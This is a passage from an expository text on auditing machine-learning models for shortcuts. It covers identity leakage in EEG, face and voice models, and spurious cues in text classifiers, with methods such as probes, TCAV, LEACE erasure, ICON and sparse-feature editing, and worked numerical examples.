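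The combination that identifies a person can be easier to find inside the network. Each layer converts the input into a list of numbers, called a representation. If the representations of Anna's recordings are close to each other and far from those of Ben's, some combination of the numbers distinguishes the two people, even if no single number does. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) looked for facial identity in general image models such as CLIP, which describes an image with 512 numbers. In one demonstration, they removed identity from CLIP by taking out 192 directions, each a weighted combination of the numbers.

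Finding identity in a model's internal representation does not show whether the model uses it to make predictions. Similarly, a doctor can make a diagnosis without reading the patient's name, even though the name is in the hospital's records.

### Probes

To probe for identity, researchers freeze the model, compute its representations of many records, and train a linear classifier on them to predict which person each record came from. They test the classifier on other records of the same people, preferably from another day. With 36 people, random guessing would be right about 1 time in 36.

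*DEFT* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on raw EEG with probes on a pretrained EEG model's output. People were much easier to identify from the model's output than from raw EEG, but task labels were only a little easier to predict. A diagnostic classifier built on this output therefore starts from features in which the person stands out more than the condition.

A powerful probe may itself learn to recognise people from traces of identity that the model merely passed on. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. One safeguard is a control task, in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success is due more to the probe than to the representation.

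A probe can also pick up features that merely correlate with the property it is meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave weight to such features even in a set-up designed to prevent this.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went beyond probes by measuring how a model's output responds to a concept. The user collects examples of the concept, such as pictures of stripes, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

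The method then asks how the score for a class would change if the representation moved slightly in that direction. For an input *x* with representation *f(x)*, and with *h* as the function that computes the class score from the representation, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in the class with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs in the class}}$$

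If moving towards "stripes" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. Any set of pictures produces some vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They accept the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. Such scores, together with a warning, led users to reject the spurious dog-breed model.

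The TCAV score comes closer than a probe to measuring use, but it can still be wrong when concepts are correlated. Suppose a layer has two numbers, one for signs of disease and one for the scanner, and the model's output for "ill" is twice the first number. The model ignores the scanner, so the correct scanner direction, (0, 1), has a sensitivity of 0. But if most of the example X-rays from that scanner show ill patients, the classifier trained to find the scanner direction will also use the disease number. Its vector might be (0.6, 0.8), which gives a sensitivity of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for every X-ray. The TCAV score is then 1, the highest possible value, for a cue the model doesn't use. Retraining the classifier won't reveal the error, because the same examples tilt the vector the same way each time.

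Identity is an awkward concept for this method because each person needs a separate vector. If Anna's vector raises the "ill" score, the model may be recognising her, or it may be detecting signs of the disease in her recordings.

### Removing identity

Another way to test for use is to remove the information and see what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this approach for language models, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes it as a test with four steps. Applied to identity, they are:

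1. Check that a probe can recognise people from the representation.
2. Remove identity and measure how much worse the model does its task.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and compare the losses.
4. Put identity back and check that performance recovers.

The third step is necessary because removing dozens of directions can damage a model whatever they contain.

Step 2 needs a precise way to remove a property. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (least-squares concept erasure) and proved that a linear classifier can't exploit a property if every class has the same average representation. More exactly, no linear classifier can then achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the input, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

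$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here *x* is a representation and *μ* is the average of all representations. *W* rescales the space so that the representations vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions correlated with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose Anna's recordings have the representations (3, 0) and (3, 2) in equal numbers, and Ben's are always (1, 1). Only the first number differs on average, so LEACE sets it to 2 for everyone. Both people's representations then average (2, 1). But Anna's second number is still 0 or 2 and Ben's is still 1, so a nonlinear probe can tell them apart perfectly. Later layers of a network are also nonlinear and could use the same difference.

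The effect of the erasure also depends on whether researchers retrain the final classifier. Leaving it unchanged tests what the existing model relies on, while retraining it tests whether the task is still possible without the erased directions. After retraining, a model that had relied heavily on identity could still perform well by using other information.

Erasure is hardest when the property is associated with the label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that if both are binary, erasure over the whole data set must either destroy the linear signal for the label or leave the property linearly readable among records with the same label. One of their data sets contains X-rays from patients with and without a collapsed lung. Some of these patients have a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition.

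A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that half of the patients are ill, that 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy have a tube, and that a representation has one number for illness and one for the tube. LEACE makes the tube number the same for everyone, but it also has to adjust the illness number:

| Patient | Illness number before | Illness number after |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, tube | 1 | 0.7 |
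| Ill, no tube | 1 | 1.3 |
| Healthy, tube | 0 | −0.3 |
| Healthy, no tube | 0 | 0.3 |

The average is now 0.5 with or without a tube, so a linear probe for the tube fails on the whole data set, but the tube is obvious among the ill patients alone. The adjustment also moved ill patients with a tube closer to healthy patients without one, reducing the gap from 1 to 0.4. With noisy data, the diagnosis would become less accurate, and an auditor might conclude that the model had used the tube even if it had used only the illness number.

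He and colleagues found the same pattern in real X-rays, where chest tubes remained detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the averages equal within each label. It restored most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed in *ICON decomposition* how far a linear probe can mislead an auditor about whether a model uses a concept. They trained a skin-cancer model on images without a microscope-lens artefact, then audited it with images in which the lens often accompanied melanoma. The model couldn't have learned to use the lens, but the probe gave it more importance as its correlation with melanoma rose, up to 12% of the total for all concepts. When the lens accompanies melanoma, a representation that reveals melanoma also helps a probe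 predict the lens.

Their own method, ICON, analyzes all the named concepts and the correct label together. It first finds the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly, subtracts them, and repeats this on what remains. It then divides the variation that each combination explains among the concepts, starting with the one with the largest weight. It credits each later concept only with the variation that the earlier ones don't explain. If sex explains 30% of the variation, and income explains 10% on its own but only 1% more once sex is known, ICON assigns 30% to sex and 1% to income. It also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains.

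ICON gave the lens less than 1% importance in the last two layers of the model trained without it. In models trained with the lens in up to 90% of the melanoma images, its importance in the output rose to 43%. The early layers of the clean model also represented the lens, but only the models that relied on it carried that information through to the prediction.

In another test, a model detected binge drinking from brain scans of middle-aged and older adults with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe identified sex, the label and several health measures, while ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the model on a subset of people in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may explain part of the drop, but the result fits ICON's attribution better than the probe's findings.

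ICON and the probe also gave different results for a model that predicts age from brain scans. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, which is easy to predict from age because older people are more often retired. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variation to age and under 1% to a few other concepts, with about 22% unexplained. A statistical test found that the predictions depended on three of eight candidate concepts once age was known. These were ICON's top three and did not include employment status.

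ICON works only with concepts that the auditor supplies and mainly detects linear relationships. Its rule for dividing credit is also a convention, and when each subject has only one label, that rule would determine how much of the variation shared by identity and the label is credited to each.

### Faces in deepfake detectors

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Identity Leakage*, asked both questions about networks that detect face-swapped images. A swapped face blends two people's faces and doesn't quite match either. The real and fake images in a training set therefore show somewhat different identities, and a detector could learn which faces belong to which group instead of detecting signs of editing.

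Linear probes could identify people from the features of five networks that had been trained on FF++, a collection of real and fake videos, and then frozen. The probes also worked on people in two other collections that the networks had never seen. The features therefore contained identity information, although the networks had not been trained to recognise people.

To find out whether identity affected the predictions, the team used an attribution score related to Shapley values. They divided each image into a grid of patches. If *f(N)* is the output for the whole image, *f(∅)* the output for a blank one, and *f({i})* the output when only patch *i* is visible, the score is

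$$I = \big[f(N) - f(\varnothing)\big] - \sum_i \big[f(\{i\}) - f(\varnothing)\big].$$

*I* is the part of the output that the patches produce together but not individually. Dong and colleagues reasoned that identity depends on how the parts of a face combine, so they used *I* to measure the influence of identity. They then checked how well *I* alone separated real images from fake ones.

| Network | AUC on FF++ | AUC on Celeb-DF, a different collection |
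|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.815 | 0.469 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.898 | 0.472 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.996 | 0.495 |
| Xception | 0.973 | 0.472 |
| EfficientNet-b3 | 0.949 | 0.444 |

The score helped a great deal on the familiar collection. Its result on the other was 0.495, slightly worse than guessing but practically the same. Dong and colleagues concluded that identity helps detectors on familiar data and misleads them elsewhere.

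However, the score *I* includes every effect that requires more than one patch. If a detector looks for a mismatch between the skin tone of the face and that of the neck, neither patch reveals it alone, so the whole effect goes into *I*, even though the mismatch is a genuine sign of editing. A distinctive mole could identify someone from a single patch, but *I* would not include that effect.

The single-patch images are also very unlike a detector's training images. If one patch on a blank background hardly changes the output, the sum in the formula is close to zero and *I* nearly equals the detector's ordinary output. The table would then mostly show that the detectors worked on familiar videos and failed on unfamiliar ones, without showing why.

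The proposed remedy, a detector that searches for small edited areas, outperformed earlier detectors on both familiar and unfamiliar data. This result fits the paper's explanation, but the detector's training also included new kinds of fake images, which could have improved performance on their own. The probes are good evidence that the features contain identity, but the evidence that the predictions use it is much weaker.

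### Five tests of EEG models

In June 2026, Lin and colleagues audited three EEG models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, for the Identity Trap, the uncertainty about what explains a good score on new people. They tested each one on four data sets, for 12 pairs of model and data set.

The first test measures how much of the variation in a representation lies between people. The researchers cut the recordings into five-second windows, averaged each person's representations, and calculated how far these averages were from the overall average. They compared the result with random numbers, for which the expected share is

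$$\frac{S-1}{N-1}$$

with *S* people and *N* windows. The second test erases identity with LEACE and trains a new linear classifier to predict the label. The table gives the range over the three models.

| Data | Label within a person | Variation between people | Multiple of random share | Change in label accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or mental arithmetic, 36 people | Varies | 27–30% | 13–15 | +6.0 to +12.0 points |
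| Rested or sleep-deprived, 36 people | Varies | 31–39% | 37–47 | +0.9 to +7.4 points |
| Alzheimer's disease, 65 people | Fixed | 46–59% | 70–89 | Undefined |
| Chronic stress, 14 people | Fixed | 18–21% | 63–71 | Undefined |

The share of variation between people exceeded the random share in all 12 pairs, by a factor of 13 to 89. These factors seem more dramatic than the percentages because they depend on the number of windows. The stress data have the smallest share of variation between people but one of the largest factors, because 14 people supplied 4,421 windows. Some of the variation may also come from the recording session, such as differences in electrode placement. The Alzheimer's data cannot separate the effects of identity and session because each person has only one recording.

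Training the whole model on the task increased the share between people in every pair, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The share associated with the label rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in all six pairs where earlier research had established an EEG marker of the condition. In the other six pairs, it fell or hardly changed.

After the erasure, a linear probe could identify almost nobody. Detection of mental arithmetic improved, which shows that differences between people had interfered with it. Suppose a feature has the value 2 when Anna rests and 3 when she calculates, while for Ben the values are 7 and 8. No single threshold separates rest from arithmetic for both people. Subtracting each person's average gives −0.5 for rest and +0.5 for arithmetic in both cases. Identity couldn't have been a shortcut to the label here, because everyone had recordings of both rest and arithmetic.

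The described procedure suggests that the eraser was fitted to everyone's recordings before people were split into training and test sets. If so, the eraser could centre a test person's recordings on that person's own average. A device with a single recording of a new patient couldn't do this, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

Accuracy also rose in three other data sets with established markers, by 4 to 27 points. In two data sets without established markers, the change ranged from −18 to +5 points, so erasing identity does not always improve an EEG model.

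### The 1/f background and the exception

The third test looks for the part of the signal that carries identity. Lin and colleagues separated the EEG's power spectrum into its 1/f background and the peaks that stand out above it, such as alpha waves. The background follows

$$\log_{10} \text{power} = b - \chi \log_{10}(\text{frequency}),$$

where *b* sets its height and *χ* its slope. If *χ* is 1, doubling the frequency halves the power, and if *χ* is 2, the power falls to a quarter. Both numbers differ between people and stay fairly stable within a person. The researchers flattened the background, rebuilt the signal and ran it through the models again.

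Removing the background lowered the identity probe's accuracy by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod in all four data sets. Removing the peaks changed it by less than 1 point, so rebuilding the signal didn't cause the drop. The probe still identified 58% to 83% of windows correctly without the background, so other features also carry identity. Removing the background also lowered LaBraM's accuracy on mental arithmetic by 8 points, so the background is useful for some tasks.

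REVE's identity probe, by contrast, was right at least 93% of the time and lost at most 1.2 percentage points when the background was removed. REVE may still use the background, because a probe with several sources of identity information can lose one and stay near its maximum accuracy. After LEACE, a nonlinear probe still identified the person from 56% of REVE's windows in the sleep data and 40% in the stress data, compared with about 7% or less for the other two models. REVE differs from them in at least five aspects of its design and training, so three models are too few to show which of these differences matters.

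The fourth test applied probes at eight depths in each network. Identity became easy to read within the first two or three blocks of layers. In the stress data, the label probe's accuracy started near chance and fell with depth, so there was no sign of a stress signal in the deeper layers.

The fifth test measures whether a condition changes everyone's representation in the same way. For each person, the researchers drew an arrow from the average for one condition to the average for the other, then measured how closely the arrows' directions matched. A value of 1 means that all the arrows point the same way, and 0 means no agreement on average. The values for mental arithmetic were low, at 0.07 to 0.15. For sleep deprivation they were about 0, so learning the change in some people would do little to help a classifier detect it in others.

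None of this resolves the Identity Trap when each person has only one label. On the Alzheimer's data, the models were right about 75% to 81% of the time under a subject-wise split, whereas on the stress data they did no better than chance. The Alzheimer's models had therefore learned something that carries over to new people, but it could be either a marker of the disease or a personal trait. Erasing identity can't determine which, because the difference between ill and healthy people is also a difference between individuals, and LEACE removes it along with everything else that distinguishes them.

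### Recognising the video instead of the emotion

A subject-wise split can also miss a shortcut unrelated to the person. In some EEG studies of emotion, everyone watches the same video clips, and the designers give each clip a label such as "positive". A model that can identify the clip can therefore predict the label, whereas identifying the viewer doesn't help. Holding out people doesn't remove this shortcut, because the new people watch the same clips.

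*How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) tested three published models on two EEG datasets. Linear probes on the models' internal representations identified which clip a participant had been shown 25% to 59% of the time, 6 to 15 times the rate expected by chance. Some of this accuracy could come from information about the emotion alone. In the dataset with five clips per emotion, knowing only the emotion would allow a correct guess 20% of the time. The probes were right 40% to 44% of the time on that dataset, so the representations contained more than the emotion.

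To see whether the predictions depended on the clips, Xu and Plataniotis retrained each model's final classifier and tested it on new people watching either familiar or unfamiliar clips. They repeated the procedure with shuffled training labels and subtracted any resulting difference in accuracy. Accuracy was 2 to 44 points lower on unfamiliar clips.

They attribute this loss to memorisation and call it a lower bound, because the earlier layers had already learned from all the clips. But some of the loss may arise because frightening clips can affect the brain in different ways, so a classifier that has learned from only a few may do badly on a new one without having memorised anything. Little made the same objection to subject-wise splits. Even so, a high score on familiar clips is no evidence that a model can recognise the emotion in a new situation.

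### A sensitivity score for voices

Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, proposed a score for single predictions that needs no access to a detector's internal features. A separate speaker-recognition model compares recording *A* with ten reference speakers. If *ℓ(A)* is the detector's output in log-odds and $\cos(A, S_i)$ is the similarity to speaker *i*, the method computes

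$$p_i = \sigma\big(\ell(A) + \alpha \cos(A, S_i)\big)$$

for each speaker. Here *σ* turns log-odds back into a probability, and *α* is 5. The Identity Sensitivity Score is the spread of the ten probabilities, from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

The audio never changes and the detector runs only once, so the score can't directly show how the detector responds to another voice. Suppose the similarities to two reference speakers are 0 and 0.2, and this changes the log-odds by 1. If the detector gives a 50% probability of a fake, the two results are 50% and 73%. If it gives 1%, they are 1% and 2.7%. These numbers would be the same for a detector that ignored identity, so a high score can mean only that the detector's output was near 50%.

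Dar and Ross found that the score predicts errors. For one detector, it distinguished wrong predictions from right ones with an AUC of 0.954, but a measure based only on how close the output was to 50% reached 0.936.

Dar and Ross also used software to change the speaker's voice in 500 genuine recordings per detector, half with the highest scores and half with the lowest. The output changed 19 times as much in the high-scoring half for one detector and 31 times as much for the other. The test changes the voice directly, but uncertain outputs probably shift more easily after any change. The converted recordings are also synthetic speech, so a good detector should respond to them even if it ignores who is speaking. A fairer test would match the two halves on the detector's original output and include conversions that keep the same speaker. They describe their results as consistent with reliance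 on identity, not as proof of it.

### Reading a probe and an erasure together

The table is for audits that erase identity from a finished model, leave its classifier unchanged, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. It applies when people have records with different labels.

| Identity probe before erasure | Accuracy on the task after erasure | What it suggests |
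|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Falls more than after random removal | The prediction uses the erased directions. They may also carry the intended signal, so repeat the test on data in which identity and label are unrelated. |
| Succeeds | Stays the same | The representation contains identity, but the prediction doesn't seem to need its linear part. A nonlinear probe can show how much is left. |
| Succeeds | Rises | Differences between people were getting in the way of the task. |
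| At chance | Stays the same | There is no sign of identity in this layer. Try a nonlinear probe and other layers. |
| At chance | Falls more than after random removal | The erasure probably removed something other than identity, or the probe had too little data. |

If the auditors retrain the classifier and its accuracy doesn't change, this shows only that the task is possible without the erased directions. The original model may still have used them. The auditors can test whether identity is enough to change a prediction by copying the relevant part of one person's representation into another's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this method as activation patching.

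When each person has only one label, erasing identity also erases the label, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model relied on identity. Auditors could borrow the idea behind TC-LEACE and erase only the differences between people within each group, ill or healthy. If the model's accuracy on people from its training data then drops towards its accuracy on new people, it was probably recognising individuals. This test doesn't resolve the Identity Trap, because the difference between the average ill person and the average healthy person remains.

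## Finding shortcuts in text classifiers and language models

A film review that contains "7 out of 10" is probably positive, and a model can learn to rely on the rating instead of the rest of the review. As Filippova and Ebert (2022) explain in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, such a model may still predict "positive" after someone rewrites the rest of the review to be negative. The cue is a combination of words, since neither "7" nor "10" alone is strong evidence of sentiment.

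Text is easier to edit than an X-ray or an EEG because an auditor can change "7" to "2" and leave every other word unchanged. An edit may still change more than the cue, since deleting "not", for example, can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, which gives auditors another kind of explanation to check.

### Planted words

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the research paper behind Filippova and Ebert's article, also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up tokens in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They used three kinds of shortcut:

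- Single token: one token marks the label 0 and another marks the label 1.
- Token in context: the same two tokens indicate the label only if a further made-up token is present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" has the label 0 because "zeroa" comes first. A review with only one of the two tokens keeps its original label.

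The team trained two kinds of model, an LSTM (an older design that reads text in sequence) and BERT, an early transformer. On test texts where the planted tokens determined the label, every model trained with those tokens was right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original texts scored 50%, so the other words could not have revealed the label.

The researchers then ranked the tokens in each text by attribution and measured precision, the share of planted tokens at the top of the ranking. For a two-token shortcut, they looked at the top two places, so a method that found only one token scored 0.5. The table shows results for short film reviews. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

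| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

For ordered pairs, the best method on the LSTM was the worst on BERT, and vice versa. Results also depended on the type of shortcut. Every method found single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but gradient length typically found only one token of a pair. Testing it only on single tokens would not have revealed this weakness.

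Small choices within a method had large effects on its precision. A token enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers), so its gradient is also a vector, which the researcher has to reduce to one number. Taking the gradient vector's length gave a precision of 1.00 for ordered pairs in BERT, while averaging its entries gave 0.42, probably because positive and negative values cancelled out. For Integrated Gradients, replacing one standard baseline token with another lowered the precision from 0.71 to 0.14.

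Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not recur in other runs. The precision figures also cover only models that relied on the planted tokens, so they don't show whether gradient length would rank a strange token highly in a model that ignored it, as attribution methods did with harmless watermarks.

### Actor names and the heads that read them

Made-up tokens that always determine the label are an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more realistic cue, the names of film actors. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews. They planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones, in only 72 reviews altogether, about 0.3% of the training data. They then changed the names in the test reviews. The table shows the model's accuracy.

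| Review | "Good" actor | Original name | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. With names in 1% of the training reviews, it fell by about 72 points. An ordinary test set would hardly reveal this, because the names would be rare and usually point to the right label.

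To find out how the name affected the output, the team ran GPT-2 on the same review with the "bad" actor's name and with a random name. They copied activations from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how the output changed. A few attention heads in late layers had the largest direct effect. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. Earlier layers had stored features of the actor at the position of the name, and these heads copied them to the end of the text, where GPT-2 produces the label.

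Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model makes a decision before it has processed the whole review. The heads are late in the network, but the information they copy comes from early in the text. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so in "starring Morgan Freeman but I dozed off", the information stored at "Freeman" can't reflect "but I dozed off". Other parts of the network can still add evidence from later words, which may be why the model correctly classified about half of the positive reviews with the "bad" actor.

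The researchers turned this finding into a method called Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads that push the output strongly towards one label, and gives token *i* the score

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{h \in H} A_{h,i}\; D(x_i V_h).$$

Here *H* is the set of selected heads, and $A_{h,i}$ is head *h*'s attention from the end of the text to token *i*. The matrix $V_h$ converts the token's activations $x_i$ into the information the head would copy, and *D* measures how far this information favours "negative" over "positive". If a head's attention to "Freeman" is 0.6 and the copied information favours "negative" by 5, the name scores 3. A word with an attention of 0.1 and a *D* of 2 scores 0.2.

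To test Head-based Token Attribution, the team compared its scores for the "bad" actor with its scores for random names in the same reviews. The random names served as a control, which the made-up tokens lacked. Head-based Token Attribution and LIME had similar AUCs, both higher than that of Integrated Gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which helps an auditor who doesn't know where to set the threshold. It also needs one run of the model per text, while LIME needed 3,000.

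Switching off the selected heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Accuracy recovered almost completely on positive reviews with the "bad" actor, but on negative reviews with the "good" actor it was still 11 points lower than with the original names.

The method can also give a high score to a token that is not a shortcut. In a model that properly uses the whole sentence, information about the label may collect at the final full stop, which would then score highly. Eshuijs and colleagues tested planted shortcuts only with actor names, so other cues may take a different route through the network.

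### UNMASK: from a proposed cue to a tested one

Some text shortcuts aren't tied to any particular word. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models for this task often rely on how many words the sentences share. Highlighting individual words shows this cue poorly.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe each suspected cue with a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Their method has four steps:

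1. A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes the code to detect them.
2. Software runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that are associated with a label. It then checks each association again on examples that it had set aside.
3. The pattern must affect predictions even on examples where it points to the wrong label.
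4. A language model edits the pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning. The researchers measure how the audited model's predictions change.

The word "never" shows why the last two steps are necessary. In the MNLI data set, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when a sentence pair contains "never". If a third of the pairs without the word are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are. This is a pattern in the data, and a model trained on it may or may not use the word.

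Step 3 looks at the exceptions. Suppose the first sentence is "The shop stayed open all night" and the second is "The shop never closed that night". The second follows from the first, so the word points to the wrong label. For a pattern associated with label *k*, the method computes

$$P(\text{model predicts } k \mid \text{pattern present, true label is not } k)$$

and compares it with the corresponding rate for examples without the pattern. If the model wrongly predicts "contradiction" for 20% of such pairs with "never" and 8% of those without it, the pattern goes on to step 4.

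The edit might change the second sentence to "The shop stayed open that night". The code from step 1 confirms that "never" is gone, and another language model checks that the correct label is unchanged. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and if the drop is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns from MNLI. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although that pattern's odds ratio was 10.

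For sentiment, the method confirmed none of 13 word patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a sentiment model should use words of praise. BERT may still use such words despite this result. If an edit replaces "wonderful" with "excellent", the review stays positive and the prediction may too, even if the model relies entirely on words of praise.

The confirmed patterns can also help repair a model, because the code can sort training examples into groups without human labels. On a test set designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%. In a data set of toxic comments, the worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups. But the advantage depended on the repair method. With another method, groups based on simple word statistics gave 69.3%,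 while groups from UNMASK gave 66.0%.

An edit can change more than the pattern it is meant to remove. In the shop example, the new sentence lacks "never" but also shares more words with the first sentence, so either change could cause a drop in the probability of "contradiction". When several patterns occur in one example, the method removes them together, so the measured effect may exaggerate the importance of each. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right label.

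Step 3 also fails if the training data contain no exceptions. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) looks for shortcuts in a classifier's weights instead. It uses a pretrained model that represents texts and short phrases in the same way. Each class's weights start as the representation of the class's name. After training, the method ranks phrases unrelated to any class by how much better they match one class's weights than the weights of the class they match least.

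In notes on chest X-rays, this method found a link between the phrase "chest examination" and the label "no finding". Notes on ill patients usually named the disease, while those on healthy patients often mentioned the examination. Adding the phrase to every note caused a 2.2% drop in the share of diseased cases that the classifier detected. The average effect was small, but the classifier also gave the label "no finding" to a sentence explicitly stating that the examination had found signs of disease.

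### Removing a gender cue with sparse features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed a gender shortcut from a classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women.

Single numbers in a language model's activations rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

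$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, $v_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is usually zero. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and *ε* is the part of *x* the autoencoder does not reproduce.

The team estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output, and kept the 67 features with large effects. After looking at texts that strongly activated each of these, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. They called the procedure SHIFT.

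The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Before the edit, the classifier's output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession 61.9% of the time. After the edit, it matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and profession 88.5%. Retraining the edited classifier on the same biased biographies raised its accuracy on profession to 93.1%, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

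The retraining is a demanding test of the removal because gender still predicted every training label perfectly. The classifier could have returned to the shortcut if enough usable information about gender had remained, but its output matched gender only 52.0% of the time.

The procedure depends on people recognising the features. When the team tried to apply it to single neurons, they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%.

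Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure on larger models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. The table shows accuracy in predicting profession. The concept-based classifier predicts from how closely a biography matches a list of concepts.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Gender features removed | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
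| Gender features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| Concept-based classifier | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

On the two Gemma models, removing the features brought accuracy on gender close to 50% but improved accuracy on profession only slightly. The original classifiers had probably learned too little about profession to do well without the gender cue. The concept-based classifier came close to the retrained one on the larger models, so sparse features offer less of an advantage there than on Pythia.

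The leftover term *ε* is another weak point, because it can contain a shortcut that the autoencoder misses. Marks and colleagues report that it contained 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for the subject matter. Accuracy on profession rose by another 1.7%, and the new features accounted for some of what the general autoencoder had left in *ε*.

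A feature's meaning can also depend on the data used to find it. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found a refusal feature using chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. A gender feature found in biographies might behave differently in job applications, so an auditor would have to check it again there.

### Recognising the writer

A text model can learn to recognise individual writers as well as cues that many people share, such as gender. In some data sets, small groups of paid annotators write many of the examples. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that models could recognise the most productive annotators and often did worse on examples by annotators whose work was not in the training data.

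How knowing the writer helps a model depends on the labels. In natural language inference, the same annotator usually writes examples for every label, so a model can't infer the label just from knowing that Anna wrote the sentence. But if Anna tends to write contradictions with "nobody" and Ben tends to use opposites, knowing who wrote a sentence makes it easier to classify. The phone data on climbing stairs had the same structure.

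The leakage is more direct when each writer has only one label. For example, a model that detects depression from social media posts can recognise people by their spelling and favourite phrases. The split and label-shuffling tests used for medical recordings apply here unchanged, with authors as the subjects.

Finding the features that reveal the writer is harder. Style is spread over punctuation, sentence length and common words, so removing names leaves most of it in place. Ravuru and Srivastava list style among the shortcuts that UNMASK can't detect, because a line of code can't capture it. Exact editing is also of little help, because rewriting Anna's post in Ben's style changes many words at once, and the prediction may change for reasons unrelated to identity. A fairer test would also rewrite the post in Anna's style and compare how much each rewrite changes the prediction.

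### Written reasoning as an explanation

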